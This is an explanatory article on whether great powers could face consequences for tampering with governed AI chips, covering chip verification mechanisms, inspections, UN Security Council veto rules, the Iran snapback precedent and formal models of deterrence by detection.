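# Whether great powers could face consequences for tampering with governed AI chips

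## Governed AI chips, inspections and the question of consequences

A governed AI chip is a computer chip for artificial intelligence with built-in mechanisms that report or limit how its owner uses it. Several research groups have proposed such chips as one basis for international agreements on AI. A state that promises to restrain its AI development cannot easily prove that it is keeping its word. Other states could check by using the chips together with declarations, inspections and separate monitoring devices. This system of rules and checks is called a verification regime. A state could try to cheat it by tampering, which means disabling, altering or deceiving the mechanisms on its chips.

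No international regime of governed AI chips and inspections is in force, so no state has ever been penalized for tampering under one. The consequences can only be inferred, and they would depend heavily on which state tampered. A small state that bought all its chips abroad could lose its supply. The United States and China are great powers, meaning states strong enough that punishing them would also hurt the punisher, and a serious agreement on AI would probably need both as members.

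### What the chips could report or limit

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, carry out many simple calculations at once, and training a modern AI model consists almost entirely of such calculations. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations to train. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would need more than three hundred years to do this, while ten thousand such chips, perfectly coordinated, would need about twelve days. Real chips lose time waiting for one another, and training runs have kept growing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines large-scale AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and puts the frontier in early 2025 closer to hundreds of thousands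 of chips.

Many proposals start with chips because advanced AI needs so many of them. A hundred thousand chips are harder to hide than an algorithm or a data set, which anyone can copy in secret, because the chips fill buildings, use a lot of power and come from a handful of suppliers.

A governed chip could report its rough location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip and sealing it in a protective enclosure. The processor could confirm the chip's approximate location, the total computation that went into a model, or the result of a safety test, without exposing the model itself.

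The same hardware could also limit how chips are used. Under a licensing scheme, a chip would run at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed licence, which the owner must keep renewing. Another limit would slow the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough bandwidth to answer users' questions but too little to join a large training run. Who writes these rules is a political choice, and the design by Petrie and colleagues allows for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

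### Why designers rely on inspectors

These mechanisms work only if they stay intact, and the party with the strongest motive to tamper with them also has the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. They judge that existing chips are probably not secure against such opponents, and they expect better-protected chips to take at least two more years to develop.

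Engineers distinguish tamper-resistant hardware, which makes interference slow and expensive, from tamper-evident hardware, which makes it hard to hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regard both as very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend the time and money. Most designers therefore set a lower goal, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence for someone to find later. Interfering with thousands of chips one at a time would also be implausibly expensive, even for a rich state. The same analysis rates interference during production as the more serious threat because it could affect a whole production run at once.

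Evidence of tampering is useless unless somebody looks for it. Baker and colleagues hold that random inspections are necessary wherever chips are tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also plan to select chips for examination, because nobody could at first consider the enclosure perfect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a verifier can demand when it suspects something. By the paper's count, only four include verification mechanisms on the chip itself. That number looks a little low, since Wasil and colleagues also list automatic reporting by chips among their methods, but the proposals clearly lean towards human inspectors.

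Harack and colleagues describe how such inspections might work. Inspectors would begin with an intensive on-site check that a data centre holds the declared equipment and nothing else. They would then return at random times, when the operator wanted to change the hardware, or when the other side issued a challenge. Cameras and other sensors would monitor the equipment between visits. Most such measures reveal nothing about the computations on the chips, which makes them easier for a secretive government to accept.

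An advanced chip contains tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine all of them without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical, either. Inspecting a sample of chips therefore works reasonably well when a cheater has to alter many of them, but badly when altering one would be enough.

A state could also avoid tampering by keeping undeclared chips in a hidden building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest point of verification: facilities with roughly 10,000 H100-class chips are mostly detectable from outside if nobody has tried to conceal them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect.

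### From tampering to a response

If inspectors find a broken seal on a rack of chips in a great power's data centre, several things have to happen before that state suffers any consequence.

Inspectors first have to establish that they have detected tampering and not an accident. AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding to challenges or misses a licence renewal may simply have failed. Harack and colleagues would treat a late renewal as a reason to inspect, but they warn that a lost connection is not reliable proof. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and finally partial penalties.

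The next step is to attribute the violation. The chips may belong to a cloud company that rents them to others, so the culprit could be the company, a customer or the government behind either of them. Aarne and Petrie point out that a verifier has to know who controls which device. Baker and colleagues would add a duty to report violations. A host government can be expected to notice a violation on its own territory sooner than a foreign inspector would, so its silence would suggest complicity. This is sensible, but it only creates a presumption, which a government can contest for a long time by denying all knowledge.

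Then an institution has to make a finding, an official conclusion that the state has broken its obligations. A suspected state can try to prevent one by refusing access. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspection, others may presume a violation when a state does this, and that an AI agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach. But a finding does not itself impose a penalty. The IAEA mainly reports apparent violations to states, principally through the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to them. The United States, China and the three other permanent members of the Council each hold a veto.

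The response comes only after all this, and researchers on AI verification have written little about it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat detection as "the endpoint of the analysis", do not specify what follows, and leave to other researchers the question of what should trigger a response. Scher and Thiergart declare enforcement out of scope, although they write in their entry on tamper-evident chips that the method catches violators without stopping them and "needs to be paired with enforcement". Wasil and colleagues had earlier listed enforcement strategies as future work, including how to keep a response proportionate to the violation. Harack and colleagues set aside most forms of enforcement because they "include the vast range of actions that are available to states", from diplomacy to war.

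These choices are reasonable given how hard the technical problem is, but they mean that a conclusion such as "states could verify this agreement" doesn't show whether a state would mind being caught breaking it.

Baker and colleagues go further than most by listing possible responses in a table. Other parties could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees or a share in the benefits of AI, or resort to cyber or physical attack. Baker and colleagues note that these options would hurt both sides, and they hope that the threat alone would deter violations. The table does not address whether anyone would believe such a threat against a nuclear-armed state with a large economy.

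Some enforcement could be built into the hardware. A chip that stops working without a licence penalises its owner automatically, and Harack and colleagues raise the idea, which they call very hypothetical, of rivals turning each other's chips up or down slightly in response to each other's conduct. But tampering is an attack on exactly these mechanisms. A state that has disabled the licence check on its chips has also disabled the penalty, at least on those chips. The threat would still work only for chips the state had not yet altered or replacements it still needed to buy.

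Two proposals name official consequences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which an Executive Council that finds a violation may require more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft gives a state five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because AI develops quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) mentions revoking licences, making chips deactivate themselves and restricting trade.

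These powers could be formidable against a weak state, but most of them need somebody's cooperation to work against a great power. The violator would have to hand over chips held in its own guarded buildings, or other governments would have to accept the cost of sanctioning a major trading partner. A council that can "call for" sanctions can only ask those governments to impose them.

### How far the mechanisms had got by late 2026

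Some of the technology is on the market. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets outsiders confirm which program ran on a chip without seeing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot test of AI models with the developer Anthropic. Harack and colleagues caution that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. When Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, many of the other devices that a treaty would need did not exist or had not been tested under pressure.

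The nearest thing to a legal mandate is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips sold abroad to include a way to show whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination such as China. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which covered the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval of the bill in March 2026.

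Industry statements conflict on whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That account rests on Foster's word. He said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

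In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and leaves the method open. Rehman, a self-described non-lawyer who quotes the text at length, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that on-site audits are only one of about four options, and that the text calls them "periodic" when they should be unannounced. The second objection is a good one, since an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

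Even if it passes, the act will be a national export control aimed at smuggling. It gives other countries no inspection rights, and the requirement in the committee's text applies only to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that stay in American data centres.

An international agreement would be meant to correct that by binding the states that wrote it along with everyone else. Scher and Thiergart say their study can be read as an answer to how the United States and China could each verify that the other is following a bilateral agreement. Suppose the verification works, and inspectors prove beyond reasonable dispute that one of those two governments has tampered with its chips. What could anyone do to a state that helped found the regime, pays for much of it and perhaps makes the chips it runs on?

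## What impunity means and what the Security Council veto blocks

Impunity means facing no imposed consequences after someone finds a violation. Great powers often seem to have it for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

A state may be exempt from the rule. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does not forbid nuclear weapons to five states, the same five that hold the veto in the UN Security Council. Its other members must go without them and admit IAEA inspectors. In autumn 2026, in a speech the UK Foreign Office published as *UN sanctions on Iranian proliferation remain fully in force*, the UK objected that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The treaty would allow the UK to enrich uranium to that level. Strictly speaking, this isn't impunity, since an exempt state has violated nothing, but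 states without the exemption may not care much about the difference.

A state bound by a rule may also be able to block a finding that it broke the rule. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of an expert panel meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the US delegation accused them of suppressing reports on their own activities. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, alleges that Russia breached the sanctions by repeatedly acquiring Iranian ballistic missiles and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. These accusations come from a rival, and because of the veto the panel will not check them. A panel's report is not a formal finding, but it gives others evidence to act on. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness,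 because it sends complaints to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

In other cases the finding stands, but the state blocks the penalty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed attempts to have the Security Council act on the ruling.

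Finally, states may not dare to impose a penalty even when it is lawful and available. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine, using a procedure that also allows it to recommend armed force against an aggressor. It has used that procedure to make a recommendation about force only once, over Korea in 1951, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. Russia's nuclear weapons are the obvious reason for caution over Ukraine, though probably not the only one. Many governments still imposed economic sanctions on Russia, so fear limited the response but did not prevent it.

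Any of these could protect a state that tampered with governed chips. A treaty might provide for inspections only in countries that import their chips. It might give the accused state a veto in the council that makes findings, or let inspectors make findings freely but give the accused a veto over penalties. It might also permit every member to stop trading with the violator, but all of them might decide they couldn't afford to. Better voting rules can keep the accused from blocking a finding or a penalty, but they can't make other members willing to bear the cost of enforcing the penalty.

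### The voting rules in the UN Charter

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter V*, requires nine votes for a procedural decision. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so it fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. The Council does not treat an abstention as a veto, although the phrase, read literally, would require all five to vote in favour. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates a handbook of the same name, discusses a 2020 resolution that passed with only one permanent member voting for it.

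The strongest states would not have joined the organisation without the veto. In 1945 the governments sponsoring the founding conference declared that permanent members could not be expected to act on such serious matters because of a decision they had opposed. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told the veto's critics that if they defeated it, they would have to report at home that they had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy.

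Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025. That figure leaves out drafts that countries never put to a vote because they expected a veto. It also includes many vetoes that protected someone other than the country casting them. Britain and France last cast vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama.

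Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Security Council can investigate a dispute and recommend a settlement. Under Chapter VII, it can impose binding sanctions or authorise military force. Article 27(3) limits the veto in decisions under Chapter VI, where "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". A permanent member should therefore abstain from a Chapter VI vote on investigating its own conduct. But the duty does not extend to Chapter VII, as Security Council Report's *Obligatory Abstentions* (2014) points out, so the same state may veto sanctions against itself.

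Council members have almost stopped observing even this narrow duty. They observed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found that they failed to do so sixteen times between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, Argentina did not vote in 1960 on its complaint that the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann had been taken from its territory to Israel. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that denied the validity of the planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member raised the rule when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been wary of having their own votes challenged in future disputes.

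Complaints have become more common since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, urges states to make more use of the rule, and in the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN members called for full adherence to it. Reviving the rule would still leave room for dispute, because lawyers disagree over when a "situation" becomes a "dispute" and who counts as a party to it, and the Council often doesn't specify which chapter a resolution belongs to. A government accused of tampering could use any of these ambiguities. One practical suggestion is to write "Chapter VI" into draft resolutions, which would at least settle which chapter applies.

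Under Article 94(2) of the Charter, if a state does not carry out an ICJ judgment, the other party may go to the Security Council. The Council may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment, but it does not have to act. The veto applies, and it is doubtful that the duty to abstain would help, because Article 94 is not part of Chapter VI.

### Nicaragua v. United States

Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ in 1984 over its support for the Contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government, and its attacks on Nicaraguan territory. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction. It lost on that point and refused to take part in the rest of the case, which went ahead without it.

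The International Court of Justice gave its judgment on 27 June 1986. Among other findings, it decided by twelve votes to three that the attacks, together with a trade embargo declared in May 1985, had violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and Nicaragua. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, was one of the three dissenters, but he had only one of the fifteen votes and no veto. The court also held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, and left the amount for later.

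Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed two draft resolutions calling for compliance. It then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 3 November 1986 the Assembly voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call urgently for full and immediate compliance (UN General Assembly, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986*, 1986). The United States did not comply, and the Assembly had no power to make it. The Nicaraguan government of Violeta Chamorro, which took office in 1990 and was on better terms with Washington, later dropped the claim, and the country never received compensation under the judgment.

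The veto blocked one way to penalize the United States, and Nicaragua, a small, poor country at war, had no other way to do so. The veto did not prevent the judgment or the vote in the Assembly.

A finding against a great power is usually harder to obtain than the case may suggest, because the ICJ can judge a state only if that state has consented in some form. The United States accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and ended its acceptance in 1985, too late to stop this case but early enough to block most later ones. A treaty on governed chips that relied on judges would have to bind its members to the court's jurisdiction in advance, and preferably prevent them from withdrawing while a case was pending.

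### Measures outside the veto's reach

Governments can still act on their own when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The UK Foreign Office announced 31 new sanctions against Russia on 1 October 2026, and no Security Council vote could have prevented them. But the UK can't oblige other countries to join in, as the Council can.

Some treaty bodies vote without a veto. One is the IAEA's Board of Governors, which voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. Within a day, Russia's ambassador told the Council that his country would not allow sanctions on Iran to return "under any circumstances", as reported in The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A majority of the Board could therefore establish the violation, but Iran's friends could still obstruct the consequences in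 the Council. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also vote without a veto, which became important after Russia vetoed Council drafts over Syria's chemical weapons.

The veto does not apply to Council decisions about procedure. In March 2026 Russia challenged the agenda of a meeting on the Iran sanctions. The Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, and the votes against from Russia and China could not block it, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts. Nine members can also send a deadlocked matter to the General Assembly under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, as the Council did after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

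The Assembly can't impose binding sanctions, but it can help preserve evidence and claims until somebody may be able to act on them. In 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. In November 2022 it recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, created one six months later. Similar steps would be worth taking after chip tampering, though a register would be of little use if the violator had meanwhile gained a lasting lead in AI.

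Since April 2022 the General Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein and a group of other states proposed the rule. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but every permanent member in this position has so far chosen to speak. The Assembly had held thirteen such debates by the end of 2025. They do not seem to have made permanent members noticeably more reluctant to use the veto, since vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. The rule may still have deterred some vetoes, but nobody can measure how many.

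During the debate over the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, the American ambassador announced that the United States would seek an independent panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a panel could publish evidence without Russian or Chinese consent, but it would have less authority with governments that regard it as an American project.

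### Penalties that take effect unless someone stops them

Normally the Council has to vote for a penalty before it takes effect, so a permanent member can block it with a veto. But once sanctions are in place, they remain until another resolution ends them, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto". According to Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), he suggested a way around it to a lawyer from one permanent member's UN mission, who immediately dismissed the idea.

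Negotiators later built something similar into the nuclear deal of 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. They worried that if Iran cheated, any of the five permanent members could veto new sanctions, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security.

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, addressed this with a procedure called snapback. A state party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, but no member could veto their return. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, warned that the precedent could be used to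 defeat the veto of all five permanent members.

According to the same website, some of the Council's sanctions committees have occasionally used another design, called "negative consensus". These committees normally decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Under negative consensus, a proposal passes unless the members agree to reject it. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule, called reverse consensus, to authorise trade retaliation.

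France, Germany and the UK triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their reasons included an Iranian stockpile of enriched uranium more than forty times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September (United Nations, *Security Council fails to adopt resolution that would continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025), a draft to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes required, so the reversed veto did not affect either result. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

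Russia and China called the procedure void. They argued that the three European states had lost the right to use it by aligning themselves with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, by keeping national sanctions on Iran and by skipping the deal's steps for settling disputes. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and the sanctions ended with it. The UK replied in a Council meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, that the three had fully complied with the resolution and that the restored sanctions bound every UN member.

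Most of the Council sided with the Europeans, but Russia and China could obstruct the result without winning the argument. The sanctions committee had no chair. In April 2026 the two countries apparently opposed American updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the expert panel. The dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees, and the Council's elected and incoming members called this the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

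The panel was especially vulnerable because its mandate, unlike the committee's, had a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains. Renewing the mandate required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. Snapback had restored the sanctions automatically but had not provided for the people needed to monitor them. *Snapback*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that Russian and Chinese refusal to comply would encourage other states to ignore the sanctions too.

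No comparable mechanism binds a permanent member. Snapback revived sanctions that the Council had already adopted against Iran with the permanent members' consent. The Council has never imposed sanctions on one of the five, so it has none to revive, and the target could veto any attempt to adopt suspended sanctions. Amending the Charter would also require the target's consent, because Article 108 requires all five to ratify an amendment.

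A separate treaty on governed chips could include a similar rule, under which a violator's chip licences or access to shared technology would lapse unless a majority of members voted to continue them. The United States and China would have to accept this before either knew which of them it would hurt. They would also have to settle in advance who appoints the inspectors, who pays them and who renews their mandate. Otherwise the penalised country could deprive the system of what it needs to operate, as Russia and China have done to the Iran committee.

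### Veto power and leverage over chips

If a violator depends on other countries for its chips, those countries could penalize it without going through the UN. The states that could apply this pressure are not the ones with the veto. The veto counts in the table come from Security Council Report, and the chip leverage ratings are rough judgments about who controls production steps that others cannot soon replace.

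| | Veto | Vetoes cast by the end of 2025 | Chip leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 94 | Very high: leading AI chip designs, design software and manufacturing equipment |
| China | Yes | 21 | Substantial: critical minerals and a chip industry of its own |
| Russia | Yes | 155 | Very low |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 30 | Low: some widely used processor designs |
| France | Yes | 18 | Low: some specialised materials and research |
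| Taiwan | No | n/a | Very high: manufacture of the most advanced chips |
| Netherlands | No | n/a | Very high: the lithography machines needed to make them |
| Japan | No | n/a | High: chemicals, wafers and equipment |
| South Korea | No | n/a | High: the fast memory that AI chips need |

China's total includes one veto from 1955, when the government in Taiwan still held the Chinese seat. Taiwan lost that seat in 1971 and is not a UN member today, although few places matter more to the supply of AI chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can win temporary seats on the Council, but without a veto. As Council president in September 2025, South Korea had to submit the draft resolution on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, and then abstained in the vote.

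Russia could veto UN sanctions for tampering but could do little to stop chip producers from refusing to supply it. The Netherlands has no veto, but it can withhold lithography machines without the Council's approval. The United States can both veto UN penalties and restrict other countries' access to chips, so it is the hardest of the nine to penalise, whether through the UN or through supply restrictions. China also has a veto but would lose more than the United States from a cut in foreign supplies.

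## Whether detection can deter a state that no one can punish

A sceptic could argue that inspecting a great power's governed chips is a waste of effort. The argument has three premises:

- Only an expected loss deters a state that wants to cheat.
- A state suffers a loss only if somebody punishes it.
- Nobody can punish a great power.

If all of these claims are true, a great power would have no reason to stop tampering with its chips even if inspectors could see it happening. The Security Council veto partly supports the claim that no one can punish a great power, but the sanctions on Russia show that the claim is too strong. The claim that a state loses something only if someone punishes it is easier to overlook and is probably the weakest part of the argument.

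### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, then at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He turned this point into a question in the title of his article *After Detection—What?* (1961). Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so he evidently thought the question might have an answer.

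Iklé distinguished four kinds of reaction to a violation: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, summarises what Iklé expected of each.

Iklé had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought political and economic sanctions would restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured government might also drop the sanctions if they endangered policies it cared about more.

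Restoration would put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. Under a nuclear test ban, Iklé's main example, the country could start testing again. Iklé doubted that this would deter anyone. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheater gains an advantage if undetected and is otherwise no worse off than before the treaty.

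Iklé therefore put more hope in a response that went beyond restoration. The injured country would see from the violation that its rival was hostile, and would arm more heavily in response. The violator might then end up weaker than if it had complied. But the injured country would have to convince its rival beforehand that it would accept the "double sacrifice" of higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race.

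Neither kind of military response depends on a vote in the Security Council. If the United States or China tampered with its chips, the other could resume the AI training that the agreement had forbidden and build more data centres on its own territory. This would be expensive, but it would not require the tampering country's permission.

When Roberts returned to the question, the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints. He counted nine major changes since 1961 but concluded that the problem itself had "changed hardly at all". Some states still signed agreements intending to cheat, and he found few cases in which other states had restored compliance without a change of government in the violating state.

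Roberts was mainly worried about Iraq and North Korea, and he looked to the permanent members of the Security Council as enforcers. His account is more discouraging when one of those members is the violator. He listed pre-emptive strikes as a possible response only where mutual assured destruction did not dominate, which excludes strikes on the largest nuclear powers. He also observed that states rarely join a coalition against cheating that does not endanger them. For example, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian states in Iraq's weapons.

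### A violation that was easy to see

A Soviet radar provided a good test of Iklé's argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union and the United States to build early-warning radars for missile attack only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. At the time, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly notice it. In 1983 the United States found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and not facing outwards.

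Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet government because it expected a response it could accept. For years it proposed arrangements that would let it keep the radar. The United States insisted on complete dismantlement, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989. His foreign minister publicly admitted the violation a month later. Detection still allowed the United States to apply pressure that eventually helped reverse the violation. Koch and her co-authors concede that the Soviet Union might have held out longer under a different leader.

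They also studied Iraq, North Korea, and Germany after the First World War. They chose cases in which states had broken their obligations, so the study cannot show how often the prospect of detection deters violations. But they think fear of detection and response had some effect on Germany in the 1920s and on Iraq. When their violations were discovered, both tried to appease the enforcers by partly complying.

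A more recent version of the argument is "deterrence by detection", a phrase General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, used in 2021. He hoped adversaries would hold back if they knew the United States would see and publicise everything they did. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, calls this a fallacy. His main example is Ukraine, which Russia invaded even though the United States published a great deal of intelligence about Russia's preparations in early 2022.

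That example is of limited use because the US government had also threatened severe sanctions, so the invasion is as much evidence against deterrence by punishment as against deterrence by exposure. Russia was also not trying to gain an advantage inside an agreement it wanted to keep. The Krasnoyarsk radar is better evidence that a great power may cheat when it expects others to notice.

### How much punishment early detection can replace

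Iklé's argument can be written as a comparison of gains and losses. Give complying with the agreement a value of zero. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect cheating, and *G* the full gain if they do not. If they do detect it, the cheater keeps part of the gain, *K*, and suffers a loss, *L*. Cheating does not pay when

(1 − p)G + p(K − L) < 0.

Rearranging this gives the smallest loss that will deter the state: *L* must exceed *K* + *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

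Suppose that *G* is 10 and the chance of detection is 90 per cent. If the cheater keeps a gain of 4 after detection, the loss has to exceed about 5.1 to deter it. If detection comes early enough that the cheater keeps nothing, a loss of about 1.1 is enough, which reduces the punishment needed by almost four-fifths. With only a 50 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed 14 if the cheater keeps 4 and 10 if it keeps nothing.

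*K* would depend mostly on timing. If inspectors find tampering in the first week of a forbidden training run, the violator has only a partly trained model, which may be of little use. If they find it after the run has finished, the violator has the full model and can copy it, and a later penalty won't erase what the violator has learned. How early inspectors must find the tampering depends on the breakout time, which is the time the violator needs to gain a lasting advantage.

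The formula also explains Iklé's remark about heads and tails. If others merely restore the earlier situation, *K* and *L* are both zero. The cheater in the example still has one chance in ten of gaining 10, so its expected gain is 1. Very good inspections can make the expected gain small, but cheating remains worthwhile as long as detection is uncertain and the cheater loses nothing by trying.

But cheating usually costs something. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a study done at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, Lippitz and Strait (1989) point out that short-notice inspections under a nuclear arms treaty can deter cheating by making it more expensive to hide. For example, a government might have to scatter its weapons factories so that satellites would not detect a concentration of activity. It would pay for this even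 if nobody ever caught it.

In the example with *K* at zero, a concealment cost above 1 would deter cheating without any punishment. For governed chips, that cost would include tampering with thousands of devices one at a time. Even a rich state would ask whether the same money would buy more computing power if spent openly.

Lippitz and Strait also include false accusations, which the simpler formula leaves out. They rank four outcomes for the inspected state. Undetected cheating is the best, with a value of 1, and a false accusation is the worst, with a value of 0. Accepted compliance has a value of *V3*, and detected cheating has a value of *V2*. If *x* is the chance of catching a cheater and *y* the chance that an honest state avoids an accusation, the state complies when

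x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

A state has less reason to be honest if it expects to be accused whatever it does. Suppose that accepted compliance is worth 0.6 to a state and detected cheating 0.2. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheaters, the state will comply even if they wrongly accuse honest states about half the time. If they catch only 60 per cent, it will comply only if they wrongly accuse honest states less than about 13 per cent of the time.

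Ordinary breakdowns in governed chips could set off many false alarms. If inspectors were quicker to accuse, they would catch more tampering but also make more false accusations. Lippitz and Strait expect visits to suspect sites to reduce such mistakes.

They warn that nobody can calculate the exact boundary between compliance and cheating in practice, because governments contain factions with different values, and those values change. The formulas are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what a state will do. They suggest that when heavy punishment isn't available, it makes sense to spend more on finding violations before the violator benefits.

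### When the loss is the agreement itself

The loss *L* can include the benefits of the agreement, which a cheater may lose because the other side stops complying, as well as any penalty that someone imposes. Appendix B of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a model in which losing these benefits is the only consequence of cheating.

Aarne and Petrie imagine two rival blocs that have agreed to restrain their AI development. Each can keep complying or secretly defect. Once one bloc detects the other's defection, it abandons the agreement too, and they race without restrictions. One bloc then wins a decisive technological advantage, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that harms both, such as a great-power war, disastrous misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

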